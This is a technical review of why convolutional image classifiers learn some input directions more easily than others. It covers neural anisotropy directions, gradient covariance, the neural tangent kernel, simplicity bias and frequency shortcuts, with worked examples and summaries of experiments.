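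Pooling restores the preference for particular frequencies. If a fixed moving average multiplies frequency k by m[k], the trainable weights have to compensate, and the penalty becomes L(|β̂[k]|/m[k])^(2/L). In the eight-sample example of average pooling, ignoring subsampling, the penalty for frequency 3 is then 2.4 times that for frequency 1 with two trainable layers. With ten layers it is only 1.2 times as large, because each layer compensates for just a small part of the attenuation. By this measure, depth weakens the preference. However, the calculation describes only the solution that training reaches, and a weakened frequency can still be slow to learn.

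Gunasekar and colleagues expect zero padding to give similar results, but note that the narrow filters of ordinary networks can change the bias. With nonlinear activations, max pooling and several filters per layer, they expect a different bias, though still related to sparsity in frequency. The theorem is therefore strong evidence about linear networks but only suggestive for ResNet-18.

The solution that training reaches can also depend on the starting weights. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (2026) analyzes networks in which each layer multiplies every coordinate by its own weight, the form that these convolutional networks take in the Fourier basis. With more than two layers and ordinary step sizes, the solution depends on the starting weights and on a correction determined by the step size and the whole path of training.

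### Skip connections

Movahedi and colleagues list skip connections among the components that can give the gradient covariance some structure, but prove nothing about their effect. A simple version of the five-pixel example suggests that a skip connection alone has little effect. Suppose the network adds the original row to the filter's output before the final layer. Because the filter weights have mean zero, the cross terms average to zero, and the skip connection adds one to every diagonal entry of the covariance. With circular padding, the entries rise from 3 to 4 and remain equal. With zero padding, they go from 2, 3, 3, 3, 2 to 3, 4, 4, 4, 3, which is slightly more even.

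Skip connections could matter more where a network reduces its resolution. There, the usual ResNet-18 skip connection is a 1×1 convolution with a stride of two, which reads only every second pixel along each axis. On the five-pixel row, a three-weight filter with zero padding and a stride of two covers the pixels 1, 2, 1, 2 and 1 times, so the diagonal entries of its gradient covariance are largest for the second and fourth pixels. Common initializations give narrower filters larger weights, so suppose the variance is 1/3 for each of the three filter weights and 1 for the single weight of the skip connection. With the skip connection, the diagonal entries are then 4/3, 2/3, 4/3, 2/3 and 4/3, which are largest for the first, third and fifth pixels instead.

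This preference for every second pixel may contribute to the comb-like spectra of ResNet-18's NADs. The example leaves out the second convolution and the normalization of a real ResNet block, so it shows only that the mechanism is possible.

The measurements don't show whether skip connections contribute to the directional bias. ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, which had the strongest bias, both have connections that bypass layers. But they are also the two deepest networks, and they use batch normalization and reduce the resolution several times. LeNet has no skip connections and still fails for some directions, so skip connections are not necessary for the bias. Training ResNet-18 on D(v) with and without skip connections would test their effect directly.

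### Normalization

Batch normalization makes the gradient covariance depend on the data, because it scales down filters that respond strongly to the training images and scales up those that respond weakly.

For example, suppose neighboring pixels have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9, and take a filter with two random Gaussian weights. Before normalization, the part of the filter that adds the two pixels is as strong on average as the part that subtracts them. But the sum varies much more across images than the difference does, so dividing by the output's standard deviation makes the average squared strength of the subtracting part √(1.9/0.1), or about 4.4, times that of the adding part. On smooth images, normalization therefore shifts the initial preference toward fine detail, the opposite of what average pooling does.

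Corollary A.4 gives the general version for one linear filter, batch normalization and global average pooling, assuming that the training data have mean zero. The smallest and largest variances within each patch of the image bound how much normalization can change each term of the gradient covariance. Normalization in the corollary divides by a separate spread at each position, whereas batch normalization in a convolutional network normally uses one spread per channel for all positions. The two forms of normalization agree if all patches have the same statistics.

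On D(v), normalization in the first layer should have almost no effect of this kind. The noise has equal variance in every direction except v, so the spread of a filter's output depends almost entirely on the size of its weights. Dividing by that spread leaves all directions about equally strong. The effect could return in later layers, because the values they receive are correlated.

NADs from Algorithm 1 can miss this effect for photographs because the algorithm uses no training images. Movahedi and colleagues found the normalized gradient covariance difficult to compute exactly because it depends on details such as kernel or patch size. They therefore removed the normalization layers from ResNet-18 and the vision transformer in their CIFAR-10 experiments. The direction of the effect follows from the mathematics of a single layer, but they did not measure its size in a full network.

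## How the initial preference persists through training

NADs are computed from networks with random weights, yet they predict which directions a network will have learned after training. This needs explaining because training changes the weights, and with them the input gradient, so a network that starts with a shallow slope along v could in principle end up with a steep one.

*What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2021) derives the NADs from the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which describes how changing the weights alters a network's outputs. Movahedi and colleagues instead track the input gradients and study the directions in which training can change them. Both groups prove theorems for simplified cases and rely on experiments for the rest.

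### The neural tangent kernel

Suppose a network gives the wrong output for an image x′. Gradient descent corrects the error by moving the weights along ∇_θ f(x′), the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. This step also changes the output for any other image x, by an amount proportional to

Θ(x, x′) = ∇_θ f(x) · ∇_θ f(x′)

The function Θ is the NTK. If Θ(x, x′) is large, whatever the network learns from x′ carries over strongly to x.

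The kernel depends on the weights, so it changes during training. A linearized network avoids this by replacing the real network with its first-order approximation around the starting weights θ₀:

f̂(x) = f_θ₀(x) + (θ − θ₀) · ∇_θ f_θ₀(x)

Its kernel stays fixed. For certain infinitely wide networks the approximation is exact, but for networks of ordinary width it is only rough.

A fixed kernel makes training easy to predict. Let K be the matrix of kernel values for all pairs of training images. With squared error and very small steps, the error along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue λ shrinks in proportion to e^(−λt) after training time t. The network therefore learns labelings that lie along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues quickly, and learns the others slowly.

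### From the kernel to the NADs

The alignment of a function g with the kernel measures how far g lies along the leading eigenvectors:

α(g) = E[g(x) Θ(x, x′) g(x′)]

The average runs over independent pairs of images. Theorem 1 of Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues gives the alignment of a linear function u · x when the pixels are independent standard Gaussian variables:

α(u) = ‖E[B(x)] u‖²

B(x) is the matrix of mixed second derivatives at the image x. The proof is short:

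1. Inserting the definition of Θ splits the average over pairs into two identical factors, so α(u) = ‖E[(u · x) ∇_θ f(x)]‖².
2. By Stein's lemma, the average of xᵢh(x) for a standard Gaussian x equals the average slope of h along pixel i. Applying this to every entry of ∇_θ f turns the expression inside the norm into E[B(x)]u.

The direction with the largest alignment is the first right singular vector of E[B(x)], and the later singular vectors are the other NADs in order. The 2020 paper on NADs used B only in an upper bound on how fast a network learns to separate two points. The formula here is exact and applies to a whole distribution of inputs.

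In the earlier example of a three-pixel network, B is the same for every input. With each pattern scaled to length one, the alignments are 0.75 for (1, 2, 1), 0.25 for (−1, 0, 1) and zero for (1, −1, 1). This network is linear in its weights, so its kernel never changes and the alignments are also the rates of learning. The network takes three times as long to learn the second pattern as the first, and it never learns the third.

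In a deep network, the link between alignment and learning is looser. Guarantees for kernel methods need more training examples when the target function has a larger kernel norm. Lemma 1 of the 2021 paper shows that the squared kernel norm of u · x is at least 1/α(u). Low alignment therefore implies a large norm, but high alignment does not ensure a small one. The paper treats alignment and the squared norm as inversely proportional, which is true if u · x is an eigenfunction of the kernel, as in the three-pixel example, but not in general.

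### Linearized networks and real ones

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues tested the new NADs on D(v) with ε = σ = 1. These settings give the images a variance of 1 in every direction, as the theorem assumes, although their components along v are always 1 or −1. They used GELU instead of ReLU, and they computed B at a blank image because averaging over data made no significant difference.

The real convolutional networks and their linearized versions both did better on the first NADs than on later ones. But the real networks were much more accurate, even though the directions came from the linear approximation. So the kernel at initialization predicts the order of difficulty but not the accuracy. For ResNet-18, part of the accuracy gap could be due to batch normalization, which linearizing the network effectively switched off.

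Linearized networks did better than real ones in another experiment, where the researchers labeled CIFAR-10 images by the sign of a single eigenfunction of the initial kernel. Accuracy again fell from the leading eigenfunctions to the later ones for both types of network. The real networks also needed more steps to fit the later eigenfunctions and moved farther from their starting weights. Replacing SGD with Adam gave the same pattern. With handwritten digits, the accuracy curves of LeNet and its linearized version crossed at around the 500th eigenfunction.

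### How the kernel rotates toward the labels

The difference between real and linearized networks comes from changes in the kernel. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues split CIFAR-10 into two groups of five classes and measured how much of the label vector lay in the span of the kernel's 50 leading eigenvectors. With 12,000 images, a random vector would score about 6% on this measure.

| Network | Before training | After training | Test accuracy |
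|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 26.0% | 63.6% | 67.6% |
| LeNet | 25.8% | 83.0% | 75.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 22.7% | 96.7% | 81.4% |

During training, the kernel rotates almost entirely toward the target function. Training LeNet on the 500th eigenfunction increased the kernel's alignment with that function far more than its alignment with any of the other first 1,000, and hardly changed the relative order of the others.

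A two-layer linear network shows why. Jiang, Cohen and Li (2025), in *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, analyze such a network, f(x) = W₂W₁x, with small starting weights. After a short time W₁ has approximately rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single vector. From their equations, the kernel is then

Θ(x, x′) = c² x · x′ + f(x) f(x′)/c²

where c is the size of the second layer's weights. The first term is the kernel of ordinary linear regression. The second favors a single function, the one that the network has already learned.

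This makes fitting faster, because the kernel now has a large eigenvalue in the direction that training is already following. But the second term contains f whether or not f is correct on new images, so if f has picked up accidental patterns, the kernel comes to favor those too.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found both effects when they trained ResNet-18 on the 400th eigenfunction and compared it with two linearized models, one built from its starting kernel and one from its final kernel. The model with the final kernel fitted the training labels much faster than the one with the starting kernel, but its test accuracy was much lower, about the same as ResNet-18's. A few epochs of training were enough to make the kernel generalize worse. For the ordinary labels in the table, by contrast, the rotation greatly improved test accuracy for some networks.

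Later studies mostly find that the rotation helps. Jiang and colleagues trained a fully connected network and a vision transformer on about 2,000 CIFAR-10 images from two classes. Larger learning rates aligned the kernel more closely with the labels, and test loss improved after periods of rising alignment. Li and Lin (2025), in *Diagonal Over-parameterization in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces as an Adaptive Feature Model*, analyze a model that learns its kernel's eigenvalues during training. This model generalizes better than a fixed kernel, especially when the starting kernel fits the target badly. *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (2025) reports a similar advantage on two CIFAR-10 classes, except within a small range of training-set sizes. In that range, data were scarce and the adapted kernel overfitted, so the fixed kernel did better.

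The two-layer formula also suggests why rotation does not change the order of the NADs. The kernel can only rotate toward what the network has started to learn, which depends on the initial kernel. *Early learning in large residual networks* (2026) points out that, to first order in the learning rate, the first gradient step always follows the initial kernel, because the kernel has not yet changed. If v is an early NAD, the first steps pick up the true signal and the rotation amplifies it, but if v is a late one, they are more likely to pick up noise. This argument is informal, since no theorem covers a deep network that trains on D(v).

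The theory and the experiments also use different loss functions. The simple rule for how the error shrinks assumes squared error, but the NAD experiments used cross-entropy, which keeps pushing outputs toward larger values even after every label is correct. *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* (2025) describes a fully connected network with 2,000 units per layer, trained with cross-entropy on six points. Its kernel diverged from its starting value as training went on.

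### How the average geometry starts to change

Movahedi and colleagues track the average geometry (the gradient covariance) throughout training. G is its value for random weights, and Gᵗ is its value at time t, averaged over networks trained from different random starts. They use the data covariance S, the sum of xxᵀ over all training images, and prove two results about the rate of change of Gᵗ at t = 0, both for the squared error.

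- **Theorem 3.1** covers fully connected networks with one hidden ReLU layer. As the number of hidden units and input dimensions grows, the rate of change becomes proportional to S.
- **Theorem 3.2** covers linear convolutional networks with one hidden layer and global average pooling. As the number of channels grows, the rate of change becomes proportional to GSG.

The two agree for the fully connected network because its G is proportional to the identity matrix, which makes GSG proportional to S. Only the data determine where that network's slopes change, while the convolutional network's architecture acts as a filter on the data.

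The three-pixel network follows the GSG rule exactly. One factor of G describes which slopes a weight change can alter, and the other describes which slopes are already present. The table shows the size of the change along each eigenvector of G, with the units of G and S chosen so that G has eigenvalues 3, 1 and 0.

| Variance of the data along (1, 2, 1), (−1, 0, 1) and (1, −1, 1) | Size of the change along each |
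|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 9, 1, 0 |
| 3, 1, 0 (the eigenvalues of G) | 27, 1, 0 |
| 0, 1, 3 (the same in reverse order) | 0, 1, 0 |

The slope along the alternating pattern never changes, even if the data vary mostly along it. If the data vary evenly across directions, the imbalance grows from 3:1 to 9:1.

### The sign of the change and the role of the labels

Both proofs give a negative constant of proportionality, so at the very start of training the average squared slopes shrink along the directions that GSG picks out. The theorems do not show the sign because they compare matrices by the absolute value of their correlation. The labels also drop out of the calculation, as Movahedi and colleagues prove for any network whose last layer is fully connected and has random Gaussian weights with mean zero. The theorems therefore describe the removal of the network's random initial outputs, not the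 learning of the task.

Linear regression shows how briefly this lasts. Suppose the correct weight along some direction is 1, the starting weights have variance 0.01, and the data have variance s along that direction in the units of S. The average squared slope at time t is

0.01 e^(−2st) + (1 − e^(−st))²

The first term is the random start, which fades during training, and the second is what the network learns from the labels. The total falls from 0.0100 to 0.0099 and then rises to 1. The labels determine nearly all of the later change, although they don't affect the initial rate of change.

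Movahedi and colleagues conjecture that the early change follows GSG in every architecture. To test this, they trained four networks to tell animals from other objects in CIFAR-10 and measured the correlation between Gᵗ and GSG. The correlation rose at the start of training. For LeNet, ResNet-18 and the vision transformer, it was clearly higher with GSG than with S alone, and for the fully connected network the two correlations were almost identical. The same thing happened when they trained a similar set of networks on random labels.

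A negative constant would make the correlation fall, so the theorems cannot explain this rise. The three-pixel network gives a better explanation. If its weights start near zero, its slopes after a short time t are proportional to tGb, where b is the sum of each training image times its label. The squared slopes then form the matrix t²GbbᵀG. Averaged over random labels of +1 and −1, bbᵀ equals S, so the matrix is again a multiple of GSG, but now a positive one. With real labels the matrix is different, but it still contains no direction that G excludes.

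The comparison between GSG and S is the strongest part of this evidence. The researchers also note that all the correlations are well above 0.02, the typical value for two random vectors with 3,072 entries. That is a weak standard, because gradient and data covariances cannot be negatively correlated. The researchers also estimated each Gᵗ from only 25 trained networks, compared with 10,000 random ones for G.

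### The geometric invariance hypothesis

The geometric invariance hypothesis extends the conjecture from the start of training to all of it. Under this hypothesis, the main changes in Gᵗ always stay within the span of the leading eigenvectors of GSG, and the slopes stay nearly unchanged along directions that G barely contains. Movahedi and colleagues describe the change as getting gradually smaller as a direction's share of G shrinks. They have not proved the hypothesis, and Theorems 3.1 and 3.2 cover only the first instant of training.

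The hypothesis would explain why ResNet-18 learned the concentric circles only when both axes of their plane were favored directions. If the network's slope cannot grow along one axis, its decision boundary cannot bend around that axis.

A more direct test compared two datasets, one drawn from a Gaussian distribution with covariance G and the other from a Gaussian with the same eigenvectors but the eigenvalues in reverse order, as in the last row of the table. Both had random labels, so the networks could only memorize. The geometry changed very little on the reversed data compared with the first dataset, as the hypothesis predicts.

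The hypothesis also fits the results of the test with artificial labels on CIFAR-10 images. That test ranked directions using the eigenvectors of GSG, and LeNet, ResNet-18 and the vision transformer were all less accurate for lower-ranked directions. The researchers ran each experiment five times and added a little noise when computing the labels to imitate labeling errors.

The follow-up on synthetic data, in which accuracy followed the eigenvalues of G, removed the influence of S by keeping the variance along u the same for every choice of u. For the linear rule, the standard deviation was 0.9 along u and 1 in the other directions, so the data were nearly isotropic. The sinusoidal rule needed a stronger signal, so the standard deviation along u was 5 for ResNet-18 and the vision transformer. The directions can still be compared fairly because the extra variance was the same for all of them.

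### When the initial geometry matters less

More training weakens the invariance. Movahedi and colleagues repeated the reversed-covariance test on ResNet-18 with 10,000 to 100,000 images. The network fit the reversed data better with more images, which seemed to contradict the hypothesis, but a larger dataset also meant more weight updates per epoch. When they increased the batch size to keep the number of updates constant, the network again had difficulty fitting the reversed data. They conclude that many updates move the weights so far from their starting point that a later Gᵗ matters more than the initial G.

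Test accuracy was more stable. ResNet-18 kept its preference for the leading directions at learning rates from 0.001 to 1, although the lowest rate reduced its accuracy. A slightly smaller LeNet kept its preference with 50,000 training images, about as many as it had weights, so the bias does not require far more weights than examples. But in the earlier experiments on D(v), ResNet-18 learned even its late NADs given enough data. Training can therefore overcome a weak initial slope, which a strict version of the hypothesis would rule out.

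The practical benefits so far are small. The researchers scored each CIFAR-10 image by how much of it lies along the leading eigenvectors of G, then trained networks without the lowest-scoring images. This raised test accuracy by at most about two percentage points for LeNet and ResNet-18, and one for the vision transformer, compared with removing the same number of images at random. In a related test, removing directions that are weak in G but strong in the data hurt accuracy less than removing random directions with the same total variance.

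The networks had no normalization layers, and all the tests on photographs used artificial or two-class tasks, except the pruning test on ordinary labels. The experiments mostly used networks with a few million weights and about 5,000 images per class. Movahedi and colleagues note in their appendix on limitations that the theorems apply to models with one or two hidden layers and hold only approximately at finite size. They make no claims about large datasets, foundation models (large models trained on broad data for many uses), regression or reinforcement learning.

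### How labels reshape the geometry

The input gradients of a trained network can depend strongly on the task. *Feature learning as alignment* (Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala, 2024) studies the average gradient outer product, which is the same kind of matrix as Gᵗ but for a single network and averaged over the training data. One experiment trained a fully connected network on a target function that sums products of neighboring inputs and uses only five of the inputs. After training, the network's matrix closely resembled the target function's, with large entries only for those five.

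This is compatible with the invariance hypothesis, because a fully connected network has no weak directions at the start and can develop slopes anywhere. But it limits what we can conclude from the label-free result, because Beaglehole and colleagues find that the early changes in a network depend on both inputs and labels. The labels disappear from Movahedi and colleagues' calculation only because it averages over random starting weights, so the labels' positive and negative effects cancel. In each individual network, the labels influence the slopes from the first step.

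The direction of early growth can also differ greatly from the final one. Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae (2026), in *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics*, analyze a two-layer linear network on data that vary much more along one direction μ than along all others. The label for an input x is β · x, where β is a unit vector. The weights first grow along Σβ, where Σ is the covariance of the data, and later turn toward β. In their main example, the variance along μ is 21 times that in other directions, and β is at an angle of about 73 degrees to μ. The early direction Σβ is only 9 degrees from μ and 64 degrees from β, yet training still reaches β.

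This network has no architectural preference for training to overcome, so the result does not refute the hypothesis. But it shows that early changes alone are poor evidence of what happens later, so the case for lasting invariance in convolutional networks depends on the tests of accuracy after training.

The NTK and the average gradient outer product give similar rankings at initialization, but they can change differently during training. In the two-layer linear network of Jiang and colleagues, large learning rates improved the NTK's alignment with the labels much more than that of the average gradient outer product.

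### A reversed ranking in generative networks

*On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* finds that initial geometry also predicts what diffusion models learn, but in the opposite order. A diffusion model generates images by removing noise step by step. Its network outputs a whole image instead of a single number, and this output estimates the direction in which the input should move to become more probable. The paper defines G as the average outer product of this output with itself over random weights, and estimates it from a million networks.

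The researchers trained diffusion models on small images that varied along only one direction v. Both a convolutional network and a transformer did best when v was an eigenvector with a small eigenvalue, whereas classifiers do best with large ones. Rotating MNIST digits, CelebA-HQ faces and CIFAR-10 photographs toward the eigenvectors with small eigenvalues also made the generated data match the real data more closely.

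The reversal is plausible because the two tasks differ. A classifier has to change its output along v, so it needs a steep slope there. A diffusion model has to push inputs back toward the data, which requires a strong output in the directions where the data do not vary and only a weak one along v. For data with variance 1 along v and a noise level of 0.1, the ideal output is about −0.99 times the input's component along v and −100 times its component in every other direction.

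In the paper's theorem for a linear model, the effect comes from the randomness of SGD. With exact gradients, the average error shrinks at the same rate for every eigenvector except the last. With random batches, the weights keep fluctuating around the solution, and the fluctuations are larger for eigenvectors with larger eigenvalues. The paper does not establish that the same mechanism operates in deep networks. It describes the setup as too different from the classifier experiments for a direct comparison and leaves the contrast to future work.

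## Which features networks choose when several are available

The experiments on D(v) gave each network one useful feature and a lot of noise. Photographs offer many useful features at once, and networks that use different ones can score the same on ordinary test images. In *A Neural Anisotropic View of Underspecification in Deep Learning*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Modas and colleagues (2021) call such tasks underspecified, because test accuracy does not show which of several possible rules a network has learned. Researchers can find out by putting two known sources of information into the training images and removing one from the test images.

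### A class marker in the training images

In their 2020 paper, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues added an artificial clue to the class of each CIFAR-10 training image. They replaced the image's component along a chosen NAD with +ε or −ε, depending on the class, where ε = 0.05. One direction can mark two classes, one with each sign, so ten classes need five directions. They had computed the NADs for grayscale images and used each one separately in the three color channels, so two consecutive NADs gave them six directions.

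The marker is too faint to see. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the direction is a single wave, the marker's wave is at most 0.0022 high, about half a brightness step in an ordinary image file.

They trained ResNet-18 on the marked images and tested it on the original test images, which have no marker, repeating this with the marker at different places in the NAD ranking. Test accuracy was very low when the marker lay along the first NADs, but the network generalized almost perfectly when the marker lay along the last ones.

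Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues suggest that training settles on the solution that separates the data using the earliest possible NADs. If so, a network given a marker partway down the ranking would learn the real features that come before the marker but not those that come after. Once the network has used the marker to bring the training error close to zero, little is left to drive further learning, as also happens when a network memorizes noise.

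The low accuracy for early NADs could also have another cause. Clean test images have natural content along the marker directions, and this can be far larger than the marker. For example, if one color channel of an image is brighter than average by 0.1, its component along the uniform-brightness direction is larger by 3.2, or 64 times ε. A network that had learned both the marker and some real features could respond to this as it would to a very strong marker for the wrong class. Setting the marker directions to zero in the test images would distinguish the two explanations. The result for late NADs is easier to interpret, because a network cannot do well on clean images without learning real features.

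The paper states that the marker makes the classes linearly separable for any ε above zero. But its formula changes only the direction assigned to the image's own class, so the image's natural content along the other marker directions can resemble another class's marker. The claim holds if the formula also sets those components to zero.

### Photographs against a linear feature

In a 2021 experiment, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues put the two sources of information in separate channels. They divided CIFAR-10 into two groups of five classes and added a fourth channel to each color photograph, containing a 32×32 image from D(v) with the same label as the photograph. A network could therefore solve the task by classifying the photograph, by checking the sign of v · x in the extra channel, or by combining the two.

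The extra channel is by far the better source, since a classifier using it can reach perfect accuracy with a flat boundary, while one using the photographs requires a complicated boundary and still makes errors.

The researchers trained three networks on 50,000 of these four-channel images, choosing v from each network's own NADs and averaging over three random starts. All three networks fitted the training set almost perfectly. Blanking out one source at test time then showed which one a network had used:

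| Network | v is an early NAD | v is a late NAD |
|---|---|---|
| MLP with two hidden layers | extra channel | extra channel |
| LeNet | extra channel | photographs |
| ResNet-18 | extra channel | photographs |

The MLP control shows that the extra channel is easy to use for every v if the architecture treats all directions alike. When v was a late NAD, the two convolutional networks learned the harder and less reliable source instead and fell short of perfect accuracy.

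The switch was abrupt, and the convolutional networks seemed unable to use both sources together. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues do not establish why. This pattern would arise if the networks came to rely on whichever source reduced the training error faster, as with the marker.

The exact point of the switch means little because the researchers chose the noise in the extra channel (σ = 3 for the MLP and ResNet-18, σ = 1 for LeNet) to make the transition clear. Without noise, ResNet-18 can learn every Fourier direction, so the switch would probably come later or disappear. Results on D(v) show that ResNet-18 can learn the late NADs with enough data, but it is uncertain whether 50,000 images of the extra channel alone would be enough. If they would, the network did not use a feature it could have learned; otherwise, the photographs were the only source it could use.

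### A line against a circle

Movahedi and colleagues made the comparison more precise by using two synthetic features. Each input has the form

x = εyu₁ + z + w

The first term is a linear feature along u₁, as in D(v). The second, z, is a random point on a circle in the plane spanned by u₂ and u₃. The circle has one radius for class +1 and another for class −1, so the network needs a curved boundary to use this feature. The noise w fills the remaining directions.

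The experiments always used early NADs, the eigenvectors of the gradient covariance with large eigenvalues, for u₂ and u₃. They then moved u₁ down the ranking and measured the test accuracy that each feature gave on its own. The networks were an MLP, LeNet, ResNet-18 and a vision transformer.

When u₁ was an early NAD, the networks used only the linear feature, with perfect accuracy on it and chance accuracy on the circles. As u₁ moved down the ranking, networks with preferred directions relied increasingly on the circles. By the rotation argument, the MLP's choice should not depend on the direction of u₁.

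The design removes a weakness of the experiment with photographs, which contain an unknown number of features of unknown difficulty. This design has exactly two features and varies only the direction of one. The networks also shifted gradually from relying on one feature to the other, so the sudden switch between photographs and the extra channel is not a general rule.

### Do networks prefer simple features?

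Simplicity bias is the claim that neural networks favor simple solutions. In one version, a network learns simple functions first and adds complexity as training goes on. In another, the network ends training with the simplest rule that fits its data. A linear boundary is the usual example of a simple rule.

The claim would explain why a network with more weights than training examples often generalizes even though it could memorize them. But a network that relies only on the simplest feature may ignore better ones, and it will fail when that feature is missing. The marker experiment with early NADs is an example.

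The results above show that networks do not always learn a linear boundary when one is available. In the D(v) experiments, several networks memorized noise with curved boundaries instead, but they may have failed to find the linear feature among the noise. That explanation is less convincing for the experiments with two features, where the networks learned a feature that generalizes but has a more complicated boundary.

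When the line and the circle both lay along favored directions, the networks used the line. Movahedi and colleagues draw the narrower conclusion that simplicity bias holds between features that are on a similar scale in the gradient covariance. Their experiments with artificial labels on CIFAR-10 are consistent with this, since accuracy fell earlier in the ranking for the more complicated rules. A simpler boundary gives a feature an advantage, but a large enough disadvantage in direction outweighs it.

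One can also keep the original claim by defining "simple" relative to the architecture. A flat boundary is geometrically simple, but a given architecture may need large or finely adjusted weights to produce it. In the eight-sample pooling example, the boundaries for frequencies 1 and 3 are equally flat, but the one for frequency 3 carries a larger penalty on weight size, and no weights can produce the one for frequency 4. By this measure, a linear feature along a late NAD is complicated for a network with pooling but simple for an MLP.

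This redefinition can become circular. If "simple" means whatever a network learns first, no experiment could count against simplicity bias. NADs avoid this problem for linear features, because researchers compute them from random weights before any training. But the NAD ranking doesn't show how far down a line must be before a circle becomes easier to learn. The NTK alignment α(g) could provide a common scale, because it has a value for every function g, linear or not. Researchers could test this by calculating α for the line and the circle in advance and predicting where the network switches from one to the other. The prediction might be only approximate, because the initial kernel predicts accuracy poorly.

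Noise complicates both definitions. The boundary for D(v) is simple, but when the noise is strong, a classifier has to find its direction very precisely. With a limited number of images, a complicated feature that stands out from the noise can be easier to learn than a simple one that doesn't.

### Frequency shortcuts

A feature can also be easy to learn because the classes differ so much in it. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, studied this with four synthetic datasets of 32×32 images. They divided the frequencies into four bands, from lowest to highest, and gave each dataset one special band, b:

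| Class | Frequencies in its images |
|---|---|
| C₀ | all bands except b, plus a fixed set of diagonal waves that no other class has |
| C₁ | all bands except b |
| C₂ | all bands |
| C₃ | only band b |

A ResNet-18 was trained on each dataset, and its performance on each class was tracked over the first 500 weight updates. It learned C₃ first in all four datasets, even when b was the highest band, and generally learned C₀ next. The network therefore learned the classes with the most distinctive frequencies first, whether those frequencies were low or high.

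This is consistent with the NAD ranking, which compares directions when the signal is equally strong along each of them, whereas C₃ differs from the other classes across a whole band. ResNet-18's NADs also mix waves from different parts of the frequency map, so a high-frequency band isn't necessarily unfavorable. Predicting which feature a network will learn requires knowing both what stands out in the data, which Wang and colleagues measure, and what the architecture picks up easily, which NADs measure. Movahedi and colleagues attempt to combine the two with the matrix GSG, which is built from the data covariance and the initial gradient covariance.

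Wang and colleagues contrast their result with regression, where networks learn low frequencies first. But "frequency" in regression usually means how quickly the output changes as the input changes, while in an image it means how quickly brightness changes from pixel to pixel. The score v · x changes steadily with x even if v is the finest possible wave, so a network can favor smooth functions without favoring smooth images.

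The same study found that some networks used only a small part of the available information. Wang and colleagues removed two of the four bands from images and tested their trained networks on the result. For the datasets whose special band was the lowest or the highest, recognition of C₂ changed by only one percentage point, although C₂ contains all four bands. They call this reliance on a few frequencies a frequency shortcut.

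They then looked for shortcuts in networks trained on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They removed one frequency at a time from the test images, measured how much the loss rose, and kept only the 5% of frequencies that mattered most for a class. The networks could still recognize container ships and Siamese cats in the filtered images. When the researchers applied the same filters to pictures of other classes, the networks tended to label those as container ships or Siamese cats too, because they had learned to treat the selected frequencies as a sign of the class regardless of what the image showed.

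Larger networks and common forms of data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) did not fully prevent reliance on the shortcut. Testing on a new dataset may not expose this reliance, because if the new images contain the same shortcut, the network appears to generalize better than it does.

### Do photographs suit these architectures?

ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 have a strong directional bias and also classify photographs well. One explanation is that the useful features of photographs lie along their early NADs. To test it, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues rewrote CIFAR-10 with the NAD order reversed:

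x′ = U flip(Uᵀx)

The columns of U are the NADs. Multiplying by Uᵀ gives the image's component along each NAD, flip reverses the order of these components, and multiplying by U turns the result back into an image. The component along the first NAD thus moves to the last, and vice versa. The operation preserves all lengths and angles, and applying it twice restores the original image, so it loses no information.

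Several convolutional networks trained with the same settings on the original and the reversed images reached close to zero training error in both cases, but their test accuracy was much lower on the reversed images. The general difficulty of the task cannot be the cause, because by the rotation argument, a fully connected network with Gaussian starting weights should do equally well on both versions.

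The paper presents this as evidence that NADs are necessary for generalization, and that years of work on image benchmarks have produced architectures with the right bias. The experiment clearly shows that convolutional networks depend on how photographs are represented. It is less clear that the order of the NADs is responsible, because the reversal also changes other things.

The main alternative explanation is that the images lose their local structure. In a photograph, neighboring pixels usually belong to the same object, and an object looks much the same when it moves a few pixels. A convolutional network's small, shared filters exploit both properties. Rotating the image space generally mixes distant pixels, so a small patch of the rotated image no longer corresponds to a small patch of the photograph. Convolutional networks might therefore do badly regardless of the order of the NADs.

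However, reversing the order does not always destroy locality. In the eight-sample pooling model, the NADs are waves ordered from slow to fast, so the reversal swaps frequency 0 with 4 and frequency 1 with 3. The cosine and sine of each frequency are tied in the ranking, and with a suitable choice among them, the reversal only changes the sign of every second pixel. For example, the slow wave 1, 0.71, 0, −0.71, ... becomes 1, −0.71, 0, 0.71, ..., which is the cosine of frequency 3.

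In this model, putting the frequencies in the wrong order is enough to do harm, even though every pixel stays in its place. For example, a uniformly bright row becomes 1, −1, 1, −1, ..., the one wave that average pooling over pairs always removes.

Both effects probably occur in real networks. Their NADs are less orderly than those of the pooling model, so reversing them should disturb neighborhoods as well. Two further experiments could separate the effects. Changing the signs of CIFAR-10 pixels in a checkerboard pattern would exchange low and high frequencies while leaving every pixel in place. A random rotation would destroy locality without systematically moving the strongest content to the least favorable directions. If the reversal hurt accuracy more than a random rotation did, the order of the NADs would have to be part of the reason.

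The training settings may also have favored the original images. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used settings that had worked well on ordinary photographs in a competition for fast training, and did not tune them. Different settings might narrow the gap.

Movahedi and colleagues removed directions instead of completely rotating the images. Removing directions that are weak in G but strong in the photographs hurt accuracy less than removing random directions.

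This result supports the alignment explanation, with two reservations. The researchers matched the two sets of directions by variance removed, so the sets could contain different numbers of directions. It is also unclear whether the networks were unable to use the removed directions or whether those directions contain little information about the classes for any classifier. Training an MLP on the same reduced images would help to decide between these explanations.

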